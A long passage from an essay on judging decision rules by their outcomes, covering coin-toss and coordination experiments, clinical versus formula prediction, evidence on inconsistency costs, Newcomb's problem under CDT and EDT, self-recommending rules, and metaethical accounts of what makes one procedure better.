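The participants tended to be young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's work. They were also willing to let a coin settle a major decision. These traits probably made them more likely than other people to follow the coin. They may also have had more to gain from change, though this is less clear. A person who visits a website to ask whether she should quit her job has probably been unhappy in it for some time, unlike someone who is undecided because a recruiter called her yesterday.

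Finally, Levitt randomised advice about a single choice, but his rule covers every choice a person is undecided about. Someone who adopts it will apply it again when she has doubts about the new job, and then about the one after that. A six-month study of one decision per person can't measure how following the rule throughout a career would affect her. The experiment does give some reason to think that people like the participants stay too often when they hesitate over leaving a job or a partner.

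### Coordinating without talking

Some rules are easier to test because the score depends only on what people choose. Thomas Schelling asked people to name "heads" or "tails" and told them that they and a partner in another room would both win a prize if their answers matched. Greene explains that under standard game theory the players should pick at random, because neither answer is better in itself. Two people who do that will match half the time.

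Schelling's respondents did better than this. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he reported that 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. If p is the share of people who choose heads, two people drawn at random match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If 36 of 42 people (86 per cent) choose heads, pairs match about 76 per cent of the time. The advantage over choosing at random shrinks quickly as choices become more evenly split. Pairs match 62.5 per cent of the time if 75 per cent choose heads, and only 52 per cent of the time if 60 per cent do.

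Schelling used the term "focal point" for an answer that people expect one another to choose. He also asked people where and when they would try to meet a partner in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, later tested such problems in a controlled experiment. Greene reports that a large majority again chose heads when trying to match a partner's choice of heads or tails.

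A single player can match more often than the average pair. If 86 per cent of possible partners say "heads", a player who always says "heads" will match 86 per cent of the time, while one who tosses a coin will match half the time. If everyone always said "heads", every pair would match. The benefit of always saying "heads" therefore depends on how many other people say it, and always saying "tails" would work just as well in a population that favoured tails.

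Schelling thought that the best rule players can find for a coordination problem is a rational rule, whatever the reasoning behind it. Greene takes this as a model for testing decision theories by their results. The evidence is convincing for the problem Schelling set, because the goal was to match and the answers show directly who would have matched. It may not hold for other players. Commuters who arrive by train may think of Grand Central Station as a place to meet, while tourists may think of the Empire State Building. Most of the experimental support comes from games in which the players have no conflict of interest. If one player wins more when both say "tails", she has a reason to hold out for tails.

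### Formulas and experts

Another kind of test applies two methods to the same cases. For example, a psychologist and a formula each predict from a patient's file whether the patient will relapse. This avoids the problem in the savings example because both methods are used on the same patients.

William Grove and colleagues' *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of this kind, covering predictions about health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than the experts. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6 to 16 per cent. In many of the rest, the two performed about equally. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview with the person.

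A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas an expert may weigh them differently on a Monday morning and a Friday afternoon. As with the library's lending records, this consistency can outweigh the loss from ignoring a relevant fact.

These results concern accuracy, which is only part of what a clinic or an employer wants. If a clinic adopts a formula that predicts relapses better, but its doctors overrule the formula whenever they disagree with it, patients may be no healthier than before. A firm's hiring formula may also become less accurate once job applicants learn which facts it counts and adjust their applications to suit (Goodhart's law). To find out what adopting a formula does, a researcher would have to assign some clinics or firms to use it and compare their results with those of the others.

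### Decision-making skill and life outcomes

If following the usual principles of good decision-making helps people, those who follow them most closely should have better lives, other things being equal. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) looked for this link among 360 adults from the Pittsburgh area. They gave each person seven sets of tasks and combined the results into one score. Some tasks tested whether people gave the same answer when the wording changed, or whether their estimates of different risks were consistent with each other. Others tested whether they could apply a stated rule correctly, or abandon a plan they had already spent money on.

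The participants also reported which bad outcomes on a list they had experienced, from a bounced cheque to bankruptcy. People who scored higher on the tasks tended to report better outcomes. The correlation was 0.29, according to UBC Sauder, a business school that catalogues such tests. The link remained after Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues allowed for background, cognitive ability and decision-making style.

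A correlation of 0.29 is modest. Squaring it gives 0.08, so differences in the task score are associated with about 8 per cent of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher score will have the better outcomes about 59 per cent of the time. That could matter across a whole population, but the score is a poor guide to any one person's outcomes.

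The study can't show that skill produced the better outcomes, because people reported things that had already happened to them. Money troubles, for example, might both cause a bounced cheque and leave someone too worried to do well on a test. Forgetful or embarrassed people may also leave things out. The tests are unlikely to be picking up just a passing mood. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, people took a youth version of the test at 19 and the adult version at 30, and their two scores were correlated even after allowing for cognitive ability. In a later review, *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020), the original researchers suggest that the skill may reflect motivation, emotion and experience as well as intelligence.

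The study also compares people, who may have reached the same score by different methods, so it doesn't show which rule to adopt. A trial that taught the skill to a random half of its participants and then tracked everyone's finances and health would come closer.

### Whether inconsistency costs people anything

Several of those seven tasks reward consistency, and the money-pump argument implies that inconsistent people can lose money without limit. *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, looked for evidence of such losses. The search found 107 articles on money pumps and related arguments, but none showed a real person being repeatedly exploited through circular preferences.

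Preference reversals are easy to produce in a laboratory. In a well-known example, one bet offers a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, while another offers an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Suppose someone prices the first at $3 and the second at $5. A trader can sell her the second for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

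Searches on this subject found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether people lost money through their reversals. All four found that people reduced their losses or their reversals once a trader began to exploit them. In one experiment, reversals fell from a third of choices at first to fewer than 5 per cent after the ninth round. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three trades.

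Arkes and colleagues found almost no evidence that other kinds of inconsistency make people worse off. None of 200 articles on preferences that change when someone adds an irrelevant option showed that the change left anyone worse off. Arkes and colleagues also asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. The researchers proposed ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed bets that broke a law of probability, but the bets were hypothetical.

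In an experiment with more than 800 people, those whose preferences changed over time even earned more on average than those whose preferences stayed the same. Choices that seem inconsistent can also follow a consistent rule. Amartya Sen imagined a polite guest who takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when there is only one, because his rule is not to take the last one.

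Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to study, or failed to publish studies that found nothing. One can also read the four trading experiments as weaker support for their case. People lost money when somebody exploited them, and presumably became more consistent because they noticed the losses. Such learning requires frequent, visible losses. Someone who buys a house or chooses a pension once or twice in her life may never discover that a different description of the same options would have changed her mind.

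The correlation of 0.29 is a second possible reply, since the score used to calculate it depends partly on consistency. Arkes and colleagues set aside an earlier study of young people by Parker and Fischhoff because it did not connect inconsistent choices with worse results in the same area of life. The same objection applies to the adult study, which combined all the tasks and all the outcomes, so it cannot show whether the consistency tasks or the others account for the correlation.

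In the most direct test of consistent beliefs that Arkes and colleagues cite, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about prostate cancer screening. They checked whether each person's probability estimates were consistent with one another and whether they were accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This shows that consistent people can be badly wrong, but with 125 people, the true correlation could easily be as high as 0.17. Berg and colleagues also found that the men's beliefs about the pros and cons of screening did not explain whether they had been screened. If beliefs made no difference to this decision, the study can't show that inconsistent beliefs are harmless in decisions that do depend on beliefs.

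There is little evidence for the popular claim that inconsistency generally makes people worse off, or for the claim that it is generally harmless. Researchers could test both claims by training a random half of participants to notice their own inconsistencies, as long as the study followed both groups through decisions that mattered to them.

| Design | What it can show | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|
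| Assigning people to rules at random | What giving people a rule does for them | Comparing those who kept to their rules instead of everyone assigned |
| Randomising advice on one choice | What the choice does for people whom the advice sways | Turning the result into a rule for all choices |
| Matching games | How well an answer coordinates with a given group | Assuming that another group will find the same answer obvious |
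| Giving two methods the same cases | Which method predicts better | Treating accurate predictions as the final goal |
| Comparing people's skill with their outcomes | Whether the two go together | Assuming that the skill caused the outcomes |
| Searching the literature for costs | Whether anyone has documented a cost | Treating missing studies as proof that there is no cost |

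## Whether a rule can be judged without presupposing it

Once a researcher has scored two rules, someone has to decide from the scores which rule to adopt, and that person already needs some way of choosing. The philosopher David Velleman argued in *Deciding How to Decide* (1997) that success therefore cannot show which principle of choice is correct.

Suppose the seven members of a club are deciding whether to run their affairs by majority vote or by unanimous consent, and four of them favour majority vote. Whichever method they use to make this decision will win, because four votes are enough if a majority can settle the question but not if the change needs everyone's consent.

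### Velleman's objection

As Verbeek presents the argument, Velleman accepts that success is a good standard for choosing an action or a plan. But choosing a principle of choice for its success is also a practical decision, so the correct principle should govern it too. We would then have to know the correct principle before we could find out which one it is. Velleman concludes that identifying the correct principle is a task for theoretical reasoning, which aims at true beliefs, and that success is the wrong standard for it.

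"Followers of R earn more than followers of S" is a factual claim, so checking it belongs to theoretical reasoning and the objection does not apply. A principle of choice is needed to go from "R earns more" to "I should adopt R". That step is often harmless. If two rules for buying books cost the same and one gives every resident more hours of reading, any principle that a library would seriously consider recommends that rule. The step causes trouble when the principles under test imply different interpretations of the scores, as CDT and EDT do.

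Velleman's second point is that almost any principle can support itself if nobody has defined success. Verbeek reports his example of a principle of always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If success means "an effort at cooperation", people who follow this principle succeed every time. That definition seems silly, but Verbeek adds that a pragmatist, who thinks a principle is right because accepting and using it brings success, is not strictly entitled to say so. On her view, a principle only has to support itself in this way.

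The payoffs from the earlier example ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if neither does, and $4 and nothing if only one refuses) show what goes wrong. Suppose the partners cooperate half the time, whatever the player does:

| Rule | Efforts at cooperation in 100 games | Refusals in 100 games | Average money per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100 | 0 | $1.50 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 100 | $2.50 |

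Each rule is certain to win one column. But neither rule mentions money, so either could win the money column. For instance, cooperating would earn more against the psychological twin discussed earlier.

In *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (1996) calls winning the formal object of a game, because "winning" just means achieving whatever the game's goal is. Someone told only to win, without being told what counts as winning, would have nothing to aim at. "Success" is similar, so it cannot serve as a goal until somebody says what the successful person gets.

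### Whether choosing is like believing

Velleman's first objection remains even if the pragmatist defines success, but Verbeek gives her a reply. If a critic asks why anyone should accept her principle, she answers that accepting it brings success. If he asks why success is the right standard, she has no further answer and doesn't think she needs one. Her reply begs the question only if accepting a principle means believing it is true. She thinks accepting one is more like taking up swimming for one's health, which nobody has to prove true.

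The pragmatist and the critic disagree about cases where merely having a principle brings rewards, as in the toxin puzzle. The pragmatist counts those rewards in the principle's favour. The critic thinks the pragmatist is telling people to believe something because the belief benefits them.

Verbeek tries to get beyond a clash of intuitions by asking what kind of procedure a principle of choice is. He calls a procedure pure if following it is necessary and sufficient for success. Dialling the right combination on a padlock is a pure procedure because it always opens the lock and no other combination does. An imperfect procedure is meant to bring success but can fail, and someone who ignores it may succeed by luck. Checking the weather forecast is an imperfect procedure for finding out whether it will rain. Someone who trusts a good forecast may be wrong when someone who trusts a horoscope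 is right, but the first person's belief is still more reasonable.

The pragmatist treats the correct principle of choice as a pure procedure, because she accepts it only on the ground that it leads to success and supposes that no rival does. Velleman treats it as an imperfect one. He thinks rational action relates to success as rational belief relates to truth, so a rational plan can fail just as a reasonable belief can be false.

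Gauthier argued that belief and action differ in this respect. A person may be able to see that her life would go better if she held a badly supported belief. Verbeek's example is someone in Stalin's Russia who would be safer if she believed everything the Communist Party claimed. But a person cannot know that an action will succeed and still consider it irrational. A lottery ticket that is a poor buy may turn out to win, but if the buyer knew that it would win, buying it would be rational under any procedure that aims at success.

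Verbeek answers that Gauthier has compared the wrong things, because belief aims at truth, not at the safety of the woman in Russia. The parallel question is whether she could recognise that ignoring the evidence would give her more true beliefs. Galileo might have arrived at a truth about falling objects by ignoring the evidence available to him. But if he had recognised it as a truth, by dropping cannon balls for example, the evidence would then have supported it, and he would not have had to ignore the evidence to believe it. Verbeek concludes that belief and action are alike, and that procedures for both are imperfect.

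His answer works for the truth of a single belief, but it is less convincing for the total number of a person's true beliefs, which is the measure he proposes. For example, a historian might recognise in advance that if she believed a sponsor's unsupported creed, the sponsor would let her into an archive where she would learn a thousand truths.

Even if Verbeek is right that principles of choice are imperfect procedures, their success could still determine which is better. Suppose one forecaster is right on 90 per cent of days and another on 80 per cent. Both use imperfect procedures, but the difference in their records is an excellent reason to prefer the first. Verbeek's argument refutes someone who thinks a correct principle never fails, but not someone who ranks principles by how well their users can expect to do.

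### Three people with the same problem

Verbeek reaches a similar conclusion. He requires a justified belief that a principle will succeed, but doesn't require it to succeed. He also thinks success isn't sufficient, and gives three examples in which people's preferences change in the same pattern but the right way to plan differs.

The first case is the woman who wanted to avoid regret. Verbeek thinks she should make a plan and stick to it, which he calls resolute planning. The second is a man tempted by an addictive drug. He would most like to try it once and stop, but he foresees that after trying it he would want to continue. Verbeek thinks the man should abstain, which is his second choice, rather than rely on willpower. Planning around one's own predictable changes of mind is called sophisticated planning.

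The third is Mark, a boy who finds girls repulsive and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He wants to stay at his local school and keep away from girls. He could protect himself against the coming change by enrolling in an all-male military school, but he would hate it there. Verbeek thinks Mark should do nothing and let his preferences change. This is myopic planning, in which a person follows whatever preferences he has at the time.

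In each example, Verbeek has to judge which preferences deserve weight before he can say what would count as success. He trusts the addict's earlier preferences over his later ones and does the opposite with Mark. He could not reach that judgment by measuring how well the three ways of planning work. He suggests that a justification should instead rest on many mutually supporting considerations, including success.

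The examples count more against the idea that one simple way of planning is always best than against comparing ways of planning. Myopic planning scores well if we specify Mark's goal as what he will want at sixteen, but badly if we specify it as what he wants at eleven. A tester could also compare the simple rules with a more complex one, such as "Stick to your plans, except where addiction or growing up is involved."

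### Methods that recommend themselves

The same circularity appears in the study of evidence. An inductive method is a systematic way of deciding how strongly to believe things given the evidence. People want an accurate one, but they need an inductive method to estimate how accurate any method is. Lewis, in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, compares this to choosing between consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines. Readers would have to know which magazine to trust before they could use its rankings to choose one.

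Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Immodesty alone proves little. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". But he considered immodesty necessary, though not sufficient, for stable trust in a method, because anyone who trusts a method that is not immodest should accept its estimate that some rival is more accurate, and switch.

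He applied the test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose a bag contains red and blue marbles. Each method adds λ imaginary draws to the real ones, half of them red and half blue, and estimates the chance that the next marble is red as

(red marbles drawn + λ/2) / (all marbles drawn + λ).

A larger λ makes the method more cautious. After a single red marble, the method gives red a probability of 1 when λ = 0, 2/3 when λ = 2, and 5/9 when λ = 8.

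Lewis proved that, under a measure of accuracy taken from Carnap, exactly one method in the family is immodest for any given sample. This might have settled which method to use, except that the immodest one has λ = 0 when no marbles have been drawn or all those drawn are the same colour. After one red marble, someone using it would be certain that the next is red, which Lewis considered extremely unreasonable.

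The result also depends on how one measures accuracy. Lewis reported in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974) that Stephen Spielman had proposed ignoring how accurate a method would be in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With that change, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence. We can see something similar by asking followers of two methods how large an error to expect in each method's forecast for the second marble, where the error is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result (1 for red, 0 for blue):

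| Who estimates | Expected error with λ = 0 | Expected error with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of λ = 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Follower of λ = 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The follower of λ = 2 thinks there is a one in three chance of a blue marble. A blue marble would make the certain forecast wrong by 1, so she expects an error of 1/3 from that forecast. She expects an error of 2/3 × (1/3)² + 1/3 × (2/3)², or about 0.22, from her own. Each follower prefers her own method, as the magazines would. A test of self-recommendation can therefore approve every candidate or only an absurd one, depending on the measure.

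### Decision rules that recommend other rules

Brian Skyrms pointed out in 1982 that choosing a rule for a whole series of decisions is itself a decision problem, so a sufficiently general rule should apply to it. Meacham uses this idea to define a self-recommending decision rule. Given an agent's beliefs and values, we can work out what a follower of the rule would do in every situation. We can also use the rule to rank all the possible strategies for those situations. The rule recommends itself if the strategy its followers would carry out is among those it ranks highest.

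A good rule can fail this test. Suppose a woman has seen a coin land heads but knows she will forget the result before she can bet on it. However good her rule is, she would rank "bet on heads" above "bet as my rule tells me at the time". Meacham excludes people who expect to forget, as well as those who expect their values to change or expect to break the rule. He still finds that EDT fails to recommend itself in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and that CDT fails to recommend itself in the case of Satan's apple.

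Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne blame disasters like Eve's on people's inability to bind themselves to a future course of action. If Eve could bind herself, the right choice under CDT would be to commit to taking a limited number of pieces. Meacham replies that this shows only that she would be all right in a different situation. He compares the defense to excusing a rule's bad advice because an omniscient person would not have needed it.

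Newcomb's problem can show the same failure in CDT. Suppose a woman learns on Thursday that a predictor will examine her on Friday and offer her the boxes on Monday. She can adopt a rule that will last until Monday, and the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time whichever rule she has. The table gives the average amount that a follower of each theory would expect from adopting each rule on Thursday and on Saturday. As before, q is the probability that the million is already in the box.

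| Who judges, and when | Adopt "take one box" | Adopt "take both" |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of CDT, Thursday | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Follower of EDT, Thursday | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| Follower of CDT, Saturday | q × $1,000,000 | q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Follower of EDT, Saturday | $950,000 | $51,000 |

On Thursday, her rule can still cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT recommends adopting the one-box rule. By Saturday, her rule can no longer affect whether the box is full, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. EDT recommends the one-box rule on both days, because adopting it remains good evidence that the box is full.

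### What the table proves

CDT does not clearly refute itself if it recommends that a woman who trusts it become a one-boxer. Lewis's argument about stable trust might seem to require her to give up CDT, but it does not carry over so easily from inductive methods. Rating another inductive method as more accurate than her own would mean admitting that her present estimates are probably worse than they could be, whereas following CDT's advice on Thursday means admitting only that being a one-boxer will cause her to be rich. She can consistently add that on Monday, with the boxes already filled, taking both would bring her $1,000 more. Parfit defended self-defeating theories of rationality in much the same way.

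CDT does not recommend converting to EDT either. A comment on the blog post *Can you control the past* discusses the rule that followers of CDT would choose for themselves, sometimes called "Son-of-CDT". Under this rule, they take one box only if the prediction comes after they adopted the rule. If the predictor had examined the woman a year earlier, she would still take both boxes. By CDT's standards, this rule is better than always taking one box, because it collects an extra $1,000 whenever her decision comes too late to affect the prediction. By EDT's standards, it is much worse in those cases, because taking both boxes has an expected payoff of $51,000, compared with $950,000 for taking one.

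The table also assumes that the rule lasts until Monday. Someone who follows CDT on Saturday will want to drop it. Let r be the probability that it survives, and suppose the predictor is equally good at foreseeing whether she will keep to it. The gain from adopting it on Thursday is then

r × $899,000.

Even a one in ten chance of keeping the rule is worth $89,900 to her, so she should try if trying takes little effort. If she is certain to change her mind, trying is worth nothing. Under CDT, she should therefore become someone who will later act against CDT, and she may not know how to do that.

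EDT has the same difficulty if she can see into both boxes before choosing:

| When she chooses a rule | CDT recommends | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Take one box | Take one box |
| After the prediction, before looking | Take both | Take one box |
| After looking | Take both | Take both |

Followers of both EDT and CDT would like to have a rule that they will later regret. EDT's advice changes when the agent looks, and CDT's changes when the predictor acts. So if failing to recommend itself counts against CDT, it counts against EDT too.

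A rule could pass this test without being a good one. For example, the rule "Always take both, and never consider adopting another rule" might recommend itself in every situation if it also ranked strategies by how often people following them take both boxes. Besides this test, Meacham appeals to intuition. He says that we are justified in accepting his theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct advice, so a person with different intuitions need not accept it.

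### Limiting the circle

Every test relies on some standard, but a tester can avoid using a disputed one. The first precaution is to state the goal without mentioning the rules, as in the money column of the cooperation table. Greene similarly leaves the question of which outcomes are good to the agent or to ethics.

The tester can then use each rival rule to score the same options and see whether the results agree. If all seven members of the club preferred majority vote, it would win under either method, and nobody would need to decide first which method to use. The two Thursday rows in the Newcomb table agree in the same way. A follower of CDT and a follower of EDT can both accept the figures and act on them, so using either theory as the judge doesn't presuppose that the other is wrong. This agreement covers only the rules being compared, so someone who makes decisions by crystal-gazing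 could still object.

Philosophers of science have looked for a way to include even the fortune-teller in the comparison. *In Search for Optimal Methods* describes Schurz's idea of meta-induction, which bases its predictions on the track records of all the available prediction methods. Its simplest version copies whichever method has done best so far, so it would copy the fortune-teller if her predictions had the best record. This works for predictions because everyone can see afterwards which were right. Decisions are harder to score because people see what their choice brought but not what another choice would have brought. That is why the one-boxers' better record in Newcomb's problem has not ended the dispute.

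When the rival rules score the options differently, the tester should publish each set of scores instead of an average. Neither side would believe an average of the two Saturday rows. Readers can learn more if they are told that the disagreement arises only when the prediction comes before the rule.

These precautions are enough for most practical comparisons. No predictor responds to how a library buys books or how an investor divides her savings, so followers of CDT and EDT would normally interpret the results of a good trial the same way. They would also agree that a person who can easily make herself a one-boxer before the prediction should do so. But they would give opposite advice to a person who first hears of the predictor on Monday, after the prediction, and they would still be deadlocked over what must stay fixed in a fair comparison.

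## What fact makes one procedure better than another

A follower of CDT and a follower of EDT would give opposite advice to the woman who first hears of the predictor on Monday. They agree about how much money each kind of chooser ends up with, so if one of them is right, some other fact should make that advice right. The same question arises for ordinary rules. If a librarian says that buying what readers request is better than buying prize-winners, what would have to be true for her to be right?

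### An argument from "better" to a fact

One argument that there must be such a fact goes as follows:

1. A claim that rule R is better than rule S can be mistaken.
2. Two cases that are alike in every other respect cannot differ in which rule is better.
3. So if R is better in one case and not in another, some other difference between the cases makes the claim true.

People can be mistaken about which procedure is better. An investor may believe that picking shares works better for her than an index fund, then check her returns after ten years and admit that she was wrong. But her mistake was about how much money she would make, so it doesn't show that people who agree about all the results can still be mistaken about which procedure is better. The possibility of mistakes also doesn't show that any claim that one procedure is better than another is true. Someone who says that one ghost is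 older than another is mistaken because there are no ghosts, and error theorists think that all claims about what people should do are false for a similar reason.

The second step is an instance of what philosophers call supervenience. If two library branches have the same readers, books and budget, and the same chances of whatever might happen next, it makes no sense to say that buying requested books is better at one and buying prize-winners is better at the other. But "every other respect" has to include a lot. Two predictors may be equally accurate, for example, yet as Sjölander's calculation implied, converting everyone to one-boxing helps only if the predictor's forecasts respond to how people decide.

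The premises support only a weaker, conditional conclusion, that if one rule really is better than another, something about the goals, the people or the problems accounts for it. Supervenience means that whether a rule is better cannot vary unless some other feature also varies. It doesn't follow that being better consists in those other features. An error theorist can accept supervenience, because if no rule is ever better than another, no two cases differ in that respect. Someone who thinks that calling a rule better only expresses approval can accept it too, since it would be inconsistent to approve of a rule for one branch and disapprove of it for an identical one.

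### Three things that "better" can mean

People use "R is better than S" to make at least three claims:

- R yields more of goal G than S does, under stated conditions.
- R is better for this person.
- This person ought to use R.

A claim about what a rule yields is an ordinary claim about what would happen if people used it. Railton (2003), in *Facts, Values, and Norms*, gives the example of a roof that collapsed under snow. A builder might explain that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight instead of two by six. We can replace this "ought" with an if-then statement: if a roof of that design is to bear that much snow, its rafters must measure at least two inches by eight. The strength of timber and the weight of snow make the statement true. Similarly, a complete comparison statement specifies the goal, the agents, the problems and the way of adopting the rule, so its truth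 depends only on how people and their surroundings would behave.

Such claims need care about what stays the same in the imagined alternative. Garfinkel (2019), in the forum post *Realism and Rationality*, asks three questions about an agent who takes one box in Newcomb's problem:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much is she most likely to get, given that she takes one box? | $1,000,000 |
| Would she get more by taking both, if the contents of the boxes stayed the same? | Yes |
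| Would she get more if she had been born a two-boxer, and the rest of the world at her birth had been the same? | No |

Nearly everyone gives these answers, whichever decision theory they prefer. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, another of his examples, two compatible facts hold about a rule of refusing to cooperate. If only one of two cooperating players had been born with the rule, that player would have made more money, but if both had been born with it, both would have made less.

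A rule that serves a person's goal better is better for her only if that goal matters to how well her life goes. Suppose a retired woman has more money than she will ever spend and loves studying companies. An index fund would earn her more money than picking shares, but it may not be better for her.

Saying that someone ought to use a rule goes further than saying the rule would be good for her, because it implies that she would be going wrong if she did not use it. A rule of lying whenever one can get away with it might be good for a skilled liar, but few people would conclude that he ought to follow it. A person may also understand a standard without seeing why it should matter to him. Railton discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who breaks his word whenever doing so benefits him. The knave can agree that his attitude is unjust and still ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton thinks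 that there are facts about justice but that they do not give every rational person a reason to be just.

Advice of the form "if you want X, you should do Y" can be read as a factual claim about how to get X or as a recommendation to do Y. A commenter on Garfinkel's post reads most such advice as a factual claim. Someone who says "If you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully" isn't endorsing murder. Garfinkel replies with an example in which Alice says that meat is the most effective source of protein, so people who want protein should eat meat. Bob answers that nobody should eat meat, however much they want protein. If Bob is disagreeing with Alice's advice and not just changing the subject, the advice must go beyond her claim about protein. The commenter suggests that Alice assumes her listeners have no other goals that count against eating meat. Both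 readings are possible, so there is good reason to report a test result as "R yielded more G" and to argue separately for any advice based on it.

### What a fully informed person would want

The simplest account of the other two claims reduces them to claims about yield. If G is the right goal, the rule that yields more of G is better for her. But it is hard to say which goal is right, since people often want things that are bad for them.

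Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning. He then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. The answer is plenty of clear liquids, so these are good for Lonnie. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make them good for him, not Lonnie-Plus's wishes, and the same facts explain why Lonnie-Plus would have those wishes. Smith (1989) describes a related family of views, dispositional theories of value, which analyse value in terms of what people are disposed to favour under suitable conditions.

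An advantage of this account is that facts about a person's good can explain what happens to him. Another traveller, Tad, is just as ill as Lonnie but wants clear liquids, drinks them and recovers. Believing that milk was good for him would not have helped Lonnie. Later, Lonnie happens to buy a bottle of 7-Up and feels better. After several such trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad. So the rule "drink clear liquids" was better for him than "drink what you crave" before he had thought of it, and he learned this from the effects.

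The account needs an adjustment before it can rank rules for choosing under uncertainty. An adviser who knew everything would recommend the winning lottery ticket, however bad its odds. To judge a rule, we have to suppose that the adviser knows the chances and the payoffs but not the outcome.

Garfinkel illustrates an objection of Parfit's to reductions of this kind. A man who cares only about pleasure and pain can accept a year of certain torture in exchange for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion equally intense good years and a lollipop. The chance is worth one good year on average, which exactly offsets the torture, so the lollipop makes accepting slightly better in expectation. A decision theorist who favours maximizing expected value concludes that he should accept, and one who favours caution concludes that he should refuse. If "should" simply meant "would maximize expected value",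 the advocate of caution would be making an elementary error, but the two theorists seem to have a serious disagreement.

A reductionist can answer that the two theorists disagree about what the man would want for himself if he were fully informed, which is not obvious to either of them. Many such arguments may well be about that. But if the theorists agree about everything the man would want, informed or not, and still give different advice, the reductionist has to say that they disagree only about words.

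### What norms are for

The psychologist Jonathan Baron starts from the purpose of norms, by which he means standards that people try to get one another to follow. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, Baron (2012) notes that researchers who hope to improve people's decisions need criteria for judging them. He does not trust moral intuitions to supply these criteria, because intuitions may come from rules of thumb that people misapply. For example, some people are reluctant to vaccinate a child when the vaccine can cause harm, even if it greatly reduces the overall chance of harm.

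In *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, Baron (1996) asks which norms people would have reason to endorse if they had no earlier commitment to any. He imagines a society that has never had a morality and is drawing up its first list of right and wrong acts. If a member shows that forbidding an act would reduce suffering, the others have a reason to agree, because they already care about their own suffering and each other's. They have no reason to agree if he only says that he has always thought the act wrong.

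Even slight concern for others can make it worthwhile to promote a norm. Suppose that persuading one listener to do good would bring a benefit of G to the speaker and to each of N other people, and that the speaker values a benefit to someone else at a fraction A of a benefit to herself. Persuading the listener is then worth

G + A × G × N

to her. If G is 1, N is 1,000 and she gives other people only 1 per cent of the weight she gives herself, the total is 1 + 10 = 11. Most of her reason to promote the norm comes from her small concern for others.

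On this account, R is a better norm than S if promoting R does more for the goals people have apart from any attachment to either rule. This is close to the definition of an instrumental justification. If Helen wants avocados only because she falsely believes they are low in calories, Baron would count her goal of staying slim but not her goal of getting avocados. When people's choices conflict with the standards by which they judge outcomes, he treats the conflict as evidence that the choices are mistaken. Scoring rules by how often people get what they choose would therefore measure the wrong thing.

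Baron concludes that if people have certain basic goals, certain norms will help them achieve those goals. The conditional form makes his conclusion easier to defend, but it leaves two gaps. First, a norm that is useful to promote may not be good for a particular person to follow, and Baron accepts that self-interest alone cannot rationally motivate people to follow a norm that requires sacrifice. Second, he asks anyone who values freedom above their other goals to explain why people who don't already share that priority should endorse it. That person could reply that Baron has ruled out their reason by deciding which goals to count.

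### Facts about what we ought to do

Realists about normative facts, as I use the term here, believe that there are facts about what people should do and that these aren't just facts about desires, bodies or money put another way. The case for this view starts from the experience of making a decision. Garfinkel quotes the philosopher David Enoch on someone choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. She asks how happy each would make her, how good she would be at it and whether her father's hopes should count. After answering these questions, she still asks what she should do, and she seems to be looking for the answer, not inventing it. G. E. Moore's "open question" argument generalizes the point. Whatever natural facts we know about two options, it still makes sense to ask which one we should choose, so the answer apparently isn't one of those facts.

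A realist can also explain why people still disagree about Newcomb's problem when they all know how much money everyone gets. On the realist's view, they disagree about a further fact, which is which choice is rational. Garfinkel finds this explanation attractive but doesn't treat it as proof, because the two sides may not really disagree about anything.

The open question argument is weaker than it looks. People who knew a great deal about water could once sensibly ask whether it was H₂O, even though it is. Railton makes a similar comparison with chemical valence, which describes how atoms combine. Physicists can explain valence through the structure of the atom, without making valence less real or adding anything to the atom. Likewise, a person may sensibly ask whether a rule that suits all her informed wishes is better for her, even if being better for her just means suiting those wishes.

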